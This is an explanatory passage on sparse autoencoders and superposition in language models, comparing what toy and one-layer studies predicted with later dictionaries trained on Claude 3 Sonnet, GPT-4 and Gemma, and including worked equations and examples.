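# Sparse dictionaries in large language models: which lessons from toy and one-layer models held

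## Background: sparse dictionaries and the studies compared

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person may be able to name. The parts it learns make up a dictionary, and the general approach is called dictionary learning. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand neural networks by breaking them into components. Early ideas about what these dictionaries would contain came from toy networks trained on artificial data in 2022 and a one-layer language model in 2023. From 2024 on, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained dictionaries on far larger models. Researchers based much of what they expected to find there on the work with small models.

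### Neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the standard design for such models, each token is represented by a vector (a list of numbers) that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP is made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The model's activations are the numbers that appear at any of these places while it processes text.

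The obvious way to interpret a language model is one neuron at a time, but this is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) noted that some neurons match a single recognisable property of the input, but that this seems rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an observer learns very little from knowing that it is active.

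A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector, while a direction is any fixed mixture of coordinates. There are good reasons to think that directions are the better unit. In word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen", so something like gender corresponds to a direction rather than a single coordinate. Most of a network's arithmetic also consists of weighted sums, and a neuron needs only one weighted sum to pick out a direction in the layer below. The residual stream has no neurons at all. One could rotate every vector in it, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a model that behaves identically, so its coordinates have no special meaning. In an MLP, by contrast, ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which makes meanings somewhat more likely to line up with neurons but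 doesn't guarantee it.

Bricken and colleagues found a direction for Arabic script that examining neurons one at a time would miss. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of their training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activate the direction and 98% of those that activate it strongly. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the direction. The neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mix of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

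A "feature" is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Elhage and colleagues could not find a definition that fully satisfied them. They settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they acknowledge is slightly circular. A smaller network may not have enough neurons to give each feature its own. In superposition, the proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Overlap causes errors when two features occur together, so it helps only if features are rare.

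Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons each represented a single feature, but gave up. Even when they allowed only one neuron to fire at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose an on-off neuron helps predict the next token in four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model can assign all its probability to the correct token in A but must split it evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Since language models are trained on this kind of loss, it was more promising to leave the model unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

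### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, passes it through one hidden layer of $m$ units, and tries to reproduce $x$ at the other end. Usually $m$ is larger than $n$. Older papers mostly call the hidden units features. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call them latents, to keep what the autoencoder has learned apart from what the language model is supposed to represent. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder, the decoder and the loss are

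$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

with the loss averaged over the training data. The encoder weights $W_e$ have one row per latent, and each row measures how far $x$ points in a certain direction. The biases $b_e$ and $b_d$ shift the zero points. ReLU then switches off every latent whose sum is negative. The decoder weights $W_d$ have one column per latent. These columns are the learned directions, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is their sum, each weighted by the activation of its latent.

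The loss has two terms. The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original vector. The L1 penalty is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each vector with few latents. Training could also lower the penalty by making the activations tiny and the decoder columns long, without using fewer latents. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every column at length 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its column. Later dictionaries often replace the L1 penalty with other ways of enforcing sparsity, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still defines the method as reconstructing the activations of one model component while only a few units are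 active.

An example with two input dimensions and three latents is small enough to work by hand. All biases are zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The decoder directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$, all of length 1, and the encoder uses the same three vectors as its rows.

| Input $x$ | Encoder sums before ReLU | Latents $f$ | Reconstruction $\hat{x}$ | Squared error | Loss |
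|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, −1.6) | −1.2, −1.6, 2.0 | 0, 0, 2.0 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 0 | 0.200 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, −1.4 | 1, 1, 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.200 |
| (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4, −0.8, 0.4 | 0.4, 0, 0.4 | (0.16, −0.32) | 0.288 | 0.368 |

The input (−1.2, −1.6) is twice $d_3$, and one latent accounts for it. The input (1, 1) is $d_1$ plus $d_2$, which are at right angles, so their latents do not interfere. The input (0.4, −0.8) is $d_1$ plus $d_3$, so the activations should be 1, 0 and 1. But $d_1$ and $d_3$ point in partly opposite directions, so each latent's activation is 0.4 instead of 1, and the reconstruction is much too small. If $d_1$ and $d_3$ hardly ever occur together, this error hardly matters. A trained autoencoder can also reduce it, because its encoder rows need not equal its decoder columns. Bricken and colleagues found that where several latents had similar decoder directions,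 their encoder directions had tilted apart, which helps distinguish the latents.

Recovering three numbers from two is impossible in general, and it can work here only because most of the three are usually zero. Mathematicians call this problem compressed sensing. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known for the general case. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic algorithms before choosing the autoencoder, a weaker method, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an autoencoder has about the same power as one MLP layer.

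Three numbers describe a dictionary. Its width is the number of latents, including any that never fire. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation vector:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

For the three inputs in the table, the width is 3, L0 is (1 + 2 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.7, and variance explained is 1 − 0.288/6.13, or about 95%. Allowing more active latents generally improves the reconstruction, so variance explained is hard to interpret without the corresponding L0.

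Neither number measures whether the latents are meaningful. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with a direction for every possible vector could reconstruct everything perfectly using one active latent per token, but nobody would learn anything from it. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, and the write-up of the successor to their release repeated the point a year later.

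### The studies and their scale

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues take lists of made-up features as input instead of language. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list $x$ into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$ and is trained to reconstruct it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$. Typical sizes were 20 features in 5 dimensions, 80 in 20 and 400 in 30. In another design, the network was trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. The advantage of these networks is that the researchers know the true features, which nobody does for a language model.

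Bricken and colleagues moved to real text but used the simplest transformer that has an MLP, with one layer and 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. They trained it twice from different random starting points to see whether the same latents would appear, and fitted dictionaries of many widths to 8 billion of its activation vectors. The effect of each latent is easy to calculate in a one-layer model because the MLP feeds almost directly into the prediction. They warned that this simplicity could also make the results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

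In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic took up that question by training three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized commercial model. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. In the widest dictionary, this was fewer than one latent in 100,000.

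OpenAI followed in June with a study of GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on the model's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network, using 64-token stretches of text. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's summary for general readers, explains the motive: the raw activations are all in use on every input, while only a small share of the concepts a person might use is relevant at any moment.

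Both companies studied closed models at one depth. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first Gemma Scope in July 2024, with more than 400 dictionaries covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third. Training them took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the sequel on 19 December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five sizes of Gemma 3 and adds tools that follow a computation across layers, including transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input.

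| Study | Date | Model | Where | Width | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | September 2022 | Toy networks | Hidden layer | No dictionary | Synthetic features |
| Bricken and colleagues | October 2023 | One-layer transformer | MLP, 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion activation vectors |
| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Set by a compute budget |
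| Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | GPT-4 | Residual stream, 5/6 of the way up | 16 million | 40 billion tokens |
| Lieberum and colleagues | July 2024 | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, part of 27B) | Attention, MLP and residual stream | About 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion tokens each |
| McDougall and colleagues | December 2025 | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | Attention, MLP and residual stream | About 16,000 to 1 million | Web-style text, then chats |

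Google's public dictionaries, presented on Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, are all for Gemma, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The company does not appear to have published a dictionary for Gemini, its commercial family. Outside researchers depend heavily on such releases. *The Model Organism Lottery*, a July 2026 study of models with deliberately planted quirks, tested sparse autoencoders only on a one-billion-parameter Gemma model because ready-made dictionaries exist for only a few models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 with stronger models, so the 2024 results are evidence about an older generation.

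The table may make the comparison between small and large models look cleaner than it is. The one-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet differ in depth, training, where the researchers took the activations, and dictionary width, so any of these could explain a difference in results. The Gemma dictionaries help because they vary width, layer and model size within one family.

### What the small models led researchers to expect

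Some of these expectations are explicit predictions by Elhage and colleagues or Bricken and colleagues. Others are findings from the one-layer model that might or might not recur in larger models.

- Real networks use superposition, and use more of it the rarer their features are. The neat geometric arrangements in the toy networks may be peculiar to them.
- Sparse autoencoders also work on frontier models, though training one might cost more than training the model did.
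- A wider dictionary splits broad latents into more specific ones. Behind the splitting there may be a definite set of "true features", of which a small dictionary gives a usable summary.
- Many latents stand for a token in a context, such as "the" in physics text, and at least some of them reflect how the model works and not just the L1 penalty.
- Latents that never fire are largely a product of training choices, and better training can reduce their number.
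- Dictionaries from separately trained models contain many of the same latents.
- Language models can take over much of the work of describing latents and checking the descriptions.
- Wider dictionaries account for more of what a model does, with a long tail of rare features left over.
- Turning a latent up or down changes the output in the way its description suggests.

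## Superposition: what toy models predicted and how real features are arranged

Elhage and colleagues built toy networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions. They varied each feature's sparsity (how often it is zero) and its importance (the weight on its error in the training loss). In one run, the network compressed 20 features into 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it.

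The researchers compared networks with and without a ReLU at the output. Without the ReLU, the network was linear and kept only the five most important of the twenty features at every level of sparsity. Storing a sixth would have reduced the error on that feature, but in a linear network the added interference with the other features always outweighs that gain. With the ReLU, the network still kept only five features when all twenty were always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones.

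### Two features in one dimension

Two features and one dimension are enough to show why the ReLU matters. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out this case exactly. The features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are independent, and each is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The layer holds a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The network reconstructs $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

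| $f_1, f_2$ | Probability | $h$ | ReLU reader's answers | Best linear estimate of $f_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 | $p$ |
| 1, 0 | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | 1, 0 | $p + ½$ |
| 0, 1 | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | 0, 1 | $p - ½$ |
| 1, 1 | $p^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 | $p$ |

The ReLU reader is right whenever at most one feature is active. When both are active, they cancel and $h$ is 0, the same as when neither is active, so no reader could tell these two inputs apart. Both features are active with probability $p^2$, and both answers are then wrong, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. The alternative is to store only $f_1$ and always answer 0 for $f_2$, which has an expected squared error of $p$. At $p = 0.05$, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for storing one feature. Sharing has the lower error whenever $p$ is below ½, or below ⅓ if the alternative guesses the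 average value $p$ for the missing feature instead of 0.

A linear reader does much worse. The variance of $h$ comes equally from $f_1$ and $f_2$, and a linear reader can't filter out the half from $f_2$. Its best estimate of $f_1$ is $p + h/2$, which explains exactly half of the variance of $f_1$ however rare the features are. The ReLU reader explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of it, or about 95% at $p = 0.05$ and 99% at $p = 0.01$. Linear probes are linear readers trained to detect one named property, so a poor probe score doesn't mean that the property is missing from the activations.

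### The switch to superposition and its geometry

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store two features in one dimension. They varied the sparsity of both features and made the second between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. Such a network has three natural solutions: keep the first feature, keep the second, or store the two in opposite directions. The loss of each solution changes smoothly with sparsity, but the best solution changes abruptly where two of the loss curves cross, so a feature jumps from being absent to sharing a dimension. The researchers call this a phase change, and their trained networks showed the same jump as the calculated losses. Shi and colleagues point to a comment published alongside the study, in which Tom McGrath found another regime. When both features are important and often active, the network may give them the same direction and so fail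 to distinguish them.

With more features and dimensions, the best arrangement is harder to find. If features are very sparse, most inputs with any active features have just one, so the loss depends mainly on how that feature disturbs the readings of the inactive ones. When two features' directions point partly away from each other, the disturbance is negative and the ReLU removes it without adding to the loss. When they point partly the same way, a small negative bias can cancel the disturbance, though it also weakens the true signal. Finding the best arrangement then resembles the Thomson problem in physics, which is to determine how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere.

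The trained networks did arrange their features in regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues found them by calculating what share of a dimension each feature has:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the vector that represents feature $i$, and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature, and the denominator adds up its overlap with every feature, including itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1. Two features in opposite directions score ½ each, three in a triangle ⅔, four in a tetrahedron ¾ and five in a pentagon ⅖. In networks with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at these fractions, and over a wide range of sparsity most features came in opposed pairs. Unequal features distorted the shapes. When the researchers made one of the five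 features in a pentagon gradually rarer, the pentagon stretched and then collapsed into two opposed pairs, and the network no longer represented the rare feature.

Each shape also fails on some inputs. Three directions at 120° in two dimensions allow perfect recovery of any feature that is active alone, but if all three features are equally active, they sum to zero and look like an input with no active features.

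### Testing the predictions on language models

A language model could use superposition without forming such regular shapes, so it helps to separate four claims in the toy results: features outnumber dimensions, each feature has a direction, few features are active at once, and the directions are spread nearly evenly.

Dictionaries are a limited test of the claims about directions and sparse activity, because the method assumes both. A sparse autoencoder can only return directions, and its training penalises activity. Templeton and colleagues treated linear directions and superposition as premises of their work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Still, these assumptions didn't guarantee that fewer than 300 active latents per token would explain most of the variance, or that people would be able to describe the latents. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found that a latent's activation tended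 to track how intense or certain the property was, as would be expected if the representation were linear. There is good evidence that many features are sparse directions, but not that all of them are. Some, such as the days of the week, may need more than one dimension.

Large dictionaries do not by themselves show that features outnumber dimensions, because researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has. Bricken and colleagues did most of their analysis with 4,096 latents for 512 neurons, and about 12 million latents in the widest Sonnet dictionary were alive at the end of training. The Gemma Scope release warned that many latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

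Some evidence for superposition doesn't depend on dictionaries. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for compound words in the early layers of open language models. Individual neurons that responded to a given compound also responded to unrelated phrases, but the sum of three neurons' activations identified one compound almost perfectly. This pattern is expected under superposition, although the experiment didn't count features and so can't show that they outnumber neurons. A simpler argument is based on vocabulary size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) points out that language models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. If each token counts as a feature, the features' directions must overlap.

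The claim about even spacing has fared worst.

### Related latents lie close together

Templeton and colleagues measured how close Sonnet's latents are to one another by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, but Sonnet's latents have close neighbours with related meanings.

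Latents for other San Francisco sights, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, lie near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County are farther away, and those for tourist destinations outside California, such as the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye, are farther still. The neighbourhood of an immunology latent has several distinct clusters, one of which concerns people with weakened immune systems. Latents for particular diseases, then immune responses, then organs lie in one direction from that cluster, and latents for antibodies and techniques such as vaccination lie in another. Latents for legal and social immunity form a separate cluster some distance away. The clusters around a latent for inner conflict are less distinct, but latents for balancing trade-offs lie near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and both groups are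 fairly far from latents for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt.

These are three chosen examples, not a measurement over the whole dictionary, but they agree with what Bricken and colleagues saw in the one-layer model in 2023. They wrote that their picture from the toy networks, in which features repel one another into a roughly even arrangement, had missed something crucial, because related features clump together. They suggested that the features in a clump may tend to be active together or may have similar effects on the output, and they suspected that the second explanation was more important.

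Elhage and colleagues had tested correlated features briefly. When features occurred together, their networks stored them at right angles to each other if there was room, side by side if there was less, and merged into a single direction if there was less still. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other. The toy networks therefore produced some clustering, but only among features that are active at the same time.

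Two latents in the one-layer model don't fit that account. Both respond to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, but one responds to single digits and the other to the other characters. A token can't be both, so the toy results suggest that the two directions should be opposed, yet they are close together. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to both latents predicting nearly the same next tokens. The toy networks couldn't show this effect because they were trained to recover every feature separately. A language model only has to predict text, so confusing two features that call for the same prediction does little to worsen its predictions.

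Correlation may still account for much of the clustering. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports networks in which overlap between correlated features is useful. Suppose texts about Alcatraz usually mention San Francisco. If the San Francisco reading rises slightly whenever Alcatraz is active, the error is usually in the right direction. In the study's networks, this constructive interference produced clusters of related words and circular arrangements like those in language models. The networks also filtered interference with ReLUs, as the original toy networks did, sometimes for the same feature. It isn't clear how much of the clustering in a large model comes from correlation and how much from features having similar effects on the output.

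The dictionaries themselves may add to this clustering. When a wider dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones, the narrow latents' directions lie close together, and they would even if the model stored only one feature there.

Features stored in similar directions can still be read separately. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the direction that stores a feature from the direction that reads it. If a "cat" feature is stored along (1, 0) and a "happy" feature along (0.8, 0.6), their cosine similarity is 0.8. Reading "cat" with (1, −4/3) and "happy" with (0, 5/3) recovers both exactly, because each reading direction is at right angles to the other feature's storage direction. However, the reading directions are longer than 1, so they also amplify interference from everything else in the layer. This is one reason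 the encoder and decoder directions of a latent can differ, and why clustered decoder directions don't by themselves show that a model fails to separate the features.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues considered one neuron and four situations, and calculated that the loss was lower when the neuron fired in two of them than when it fired in one, even though a single neuron leaves no room for overlapping directions. The mixed neuron does better because an on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time. Squared error doesn't always have this effect, so Bricken and colleagues had some reason to expect that the latents of sparse autoencoders, which train on squared error, would avoid the problem.

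Neurons can also be polysemantic because the features' directions don't line up with individual neurons. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features, each aligned with its own neuron. Rotating the features' directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident in training. Even in small networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own, random starting weights may put several features on the same neuron, and training may leave them there. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition. Stronger evidence would show that the features' directions overlap and that one can still recover more features than there are dimensions.

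### How much fits in a layer

Liu and colleagues used a version of the toy network to explain why larger language models have lower loss. They controlled the amount of superposition separately from the data by changing weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights. With weak superposition, the network stored only the most frequent features, and the loss was roughly the total frequency of those it dropped. How fast the loss fell with width depended on how quickly frequencies declined from common features to rare ones. With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from overlaps between them. This loss fell in proportion to 1/width for a broad range of frequency distributions.

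This follows from geometry. If $n$ directions of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$. For 50,000 tokens in 4,000 dimensions it is about 0.015. Squared error depends on the square of the overlap, so doubling the width halves the loss.

In four families of open models, loss was inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91, close to the predicted exponent of 1. This is some of the most direct evidence for strong superposition in real language models, but Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and examined only the final layer, which turns activations into predictions. The match doesn't show how features are arranged in the middle of a model, where Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries.

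Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be to store $m$ features when up to $k$ of them are active at once. The layer needs a width of around $k \log(m/k)$ if the features are recovered by searching for the sparsest explanation of the activations, and nearly $k^2 \log m$ if they are read out linearly. The linear case has a factor of $k^2$ because interference from the active features adds up. To keep the total error below $\epsilon$ when $k$ features are active, each overlap should be below about $\epsilon/k$. Random directions in a layer of width $d$ overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ has to grow with $(k/\epsilon)^2$.

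For a fixed $k$, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with width, which supports the basic idea of superposition. The main limit is the number of features active at once. Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear reader helps very little when the reader must succeed on every allowed combination of features, as Garg and colleagues require. The ReLU helped a great deal in the case of two features in one dimension because the one combination on which that reader fails is rare, so it still does well on average.

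Large models probably rely on rarity in the same way. With 300 active features, $k^2$ is 90,000, far more than the few thousand dimensions of a layer of ordinary width. The comparison is rough, since the formulas leave out constants, the lower bound applies only to much smaller values of $k$, and active latents may not correspond one to one with active features. Still, it suggests that such a layer can't guarantee accurate readings for every combination of features.

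Computing with features in superposition is harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a dispute about a task similar to the absolute-value task in the original toy study. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to 100 features, and its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended linear component of the task, and the advantage disappeared when they removed that component. Also in 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that training on squared error again led the network to handle half the features and drop the others. When they changed the loss to penalise large errors more heavily, the network handled all 100, using five to seven neurons for each. Squared error alone therefore did not produce shared computation on this task, although it had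 produced shared storage in the original toy networks.

### Finding the features again

Evidence that models use superposition does not show that a sparse autoencoder undoes it. The results on width assume that the features' directions are already known, but a sparse autoencoder has to find them from activations alone. Different sets of directions may reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis in which even the best possible sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. They also cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

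*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) sets out conditions under which a model's features would be more than a convenient choice by the researcher. It assumes that every activation vector is exactly a sparse, non-negative combination of directions from a well-behaved set. The paper compares this set to a vocabulary in which losing even one word would double the number of words needed to describe some situation perfectly. The Sonnet dictionaries do not fit activations exactly, since they leave part of the variance unexplained.

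Even if we had the correct features, a network's weights would appear to connect unrelated features wherever their directions overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard these interference weights as a central obstacle to understanding how a model works in general from its features and weights. They studied attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on a single example, mainly to avoid this problem.

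## From one layer's neurons to the residual stream of deep models

Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on MLP activations because the MLP was the part of the one-layer model that nobody could explain. Researchers had already analysed an attention-only one-layer transformer by rewriting its equations to eliminate the hidden states, but this method doesn't work when the model contains an MLP with a ReLU.

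The only MLP in such a model is also the last, so very little happens between a latent and the prediction. One matrix adds the neurons' activations to the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the result, and the unembedding matrix turns it into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Apart from the rescaling, these steps are fixed and linear. With a latent's decoder direction $d_i$ written as a row, its effect on the logits is approximately

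$$d_i \, W_{\text{down}} \, \pi \, L \, W_{\text{unembed}}$$

where $\pi$ removes the mean and $L$ is a fixed approximation of the rescaling. The product is a list with one number per token, which gives the change in that token's logit per unit of the latent's activation. Nobody has to run the model to get this list, and it is the same for every prompt.

The list was also an independent check, since the autoencoder had no access to the model's output during training. For the Arabic-script latent, most tokens had weights near zero, while Arabic characters and fragments of them formed a small group with much higher weights. These weights could still have been misleading if they were too small to matter, or if other latents had already ruled those tokens out. Bricken and colleagues therefore subtracted the latent from the activations and ran the rest of the model. Predictions of Arabic tokens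 got worse, and the prediction of a full stop in the same text improved.

### Tracing effects through later layers

In the middle of a deep model, one can still multiply a latent's direction by the unembedding matrix, but the result covers only the path that bypasses all the later layers. Those layers also respond to the direction, in ways that depend on the rest of the text. The rule that a stronger activation has a larger effect holds almost exactly in a one-layer model but has only heuristic support in deeper ones.

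Templeton and colleagues replaced the fixed list with measurements on individual prompts. In ablation, they set one latent to zero at one token and ran the rest of Sonnet, which gives the full effect but takes a separate run for every active latent. Attribution is a cheaper estimate. The researchers choose two candidate next tokens, $t$ and $u$, and calculate

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i \; d_i \cdot \nabla_x \left(\text{logit}_t - \text{logit}_u\right)$$

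The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how the gap between the two logits changes as the residual stream moves in each direction. It only needs to be calculated once for all the latents.

Attribution treats the later layers as linear. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$, and a latent's contribution of 2 is the only contribution to $h$. The neuron's output is 1 and its slope is 1, so the attribution, which is the slope times the contribution, is 2. Removing the latent lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the real effect is 1. In the Sonnet case studies, attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8, which is good enough to use attribution for choosing which latents to ablate.

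One of these prompts asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents that most favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation and the California latent 97th, so a search for the most active latents would have missed them. When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. A mid-layer latent's effects therefore depend on the prompt and can't be summarised in a single list, as they could in the one-layer model.

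Templeton and colleagues call this example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important latents mostly represented the input or the output and revealed no intermediate steps. They also used clamping, which holds a latent at a chosen value, often several times its usual maximum, to test whether the output changes as the latent's description suggests.

### Why the residual stream, and which layer

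Templeton and colleagues moved from the MLP to the residual stream at the middle of Sonnet for three reasons. The stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons, so dictionaries take less compute to train. It also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, which should help with features that several layers compute together. Finally, the researchers expected the middle of the model to contain more abstract features. However, a dictionary trained on the stream doesn't identify which layer computed a feature.

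Gao and colleagues used a later layer, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, because they wanted one near the end that had many features but was not yet specialised for predicting the next token. Their evidence on depth comes from a much smaller model, GPT-2 small, where they trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents at different layers. Latents in earlier layers were easier to explain as patterns of tokens, while those in later layers better matched a set of known properties and affected fewer output tokens. However, replacing the activations with their reconstruction harmed predictions more in later layers, and early tests on the last layer gave noticeably worse latents.

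Neither choice is clearly better, and results from a sweep over GPT-2 small may not apply to either model. The Gemma 3 dictionaries allow a fairer comparison of depths. McDougall and colleagues trained the widest choice of sizes at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model.

They also found that substituting a dictionary's reconstruction for the real activations raised the language model's loss more for residual-stream dictionaries than for MLP or attention ones, although the share of variance left unexplained was roughly the same. This is probably because an MLP reconstruction changes only one layer's contribution and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged, while an error in the stream itself affects all the information that later layers receive.

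### Features spread over several layers

In cross-layer superposition, a model spreads the computation of one feature over several layers. This is plausible because the residual stream is a running sum, so two neighbouring layers receive nearly the same input and can work almost in parallel. It therefore makes little difference in training whether layer 17 or layer 18 computes a feature.

Suppose that a model represents "this text is in French" along one direction, and that layers 5 and 6 each write half of it. Each layer's MLP also responds to recipes, with opposite signs:

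| Text | Layer 5 writes | Layer 6 writes | Total after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, not a recipe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recipe, not French | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| French recipe | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

Only the sum of the two layers' outputs is a clean French feature. A dictionary trained on one MLP would find a weak direction that mixes French with recipes. A dictionary trained on the residual stream after layer 6 could find the clean feature, but one trained after layer 5 would still find the incomplete mixture. Templeton and colleagues therefore regarded the residual stream as only a partial solution, because later layers may still be completing some features wherever the dictionary is placed.

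### Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder addresses a related problem. A latent before an MLP typically affects a latent after it through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes the connection hard to follow. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, proposed letting a transcoder stand in for the MLP, with input $x$ and predicted output $\hat{y}$:

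$$f = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d f + b_d$$

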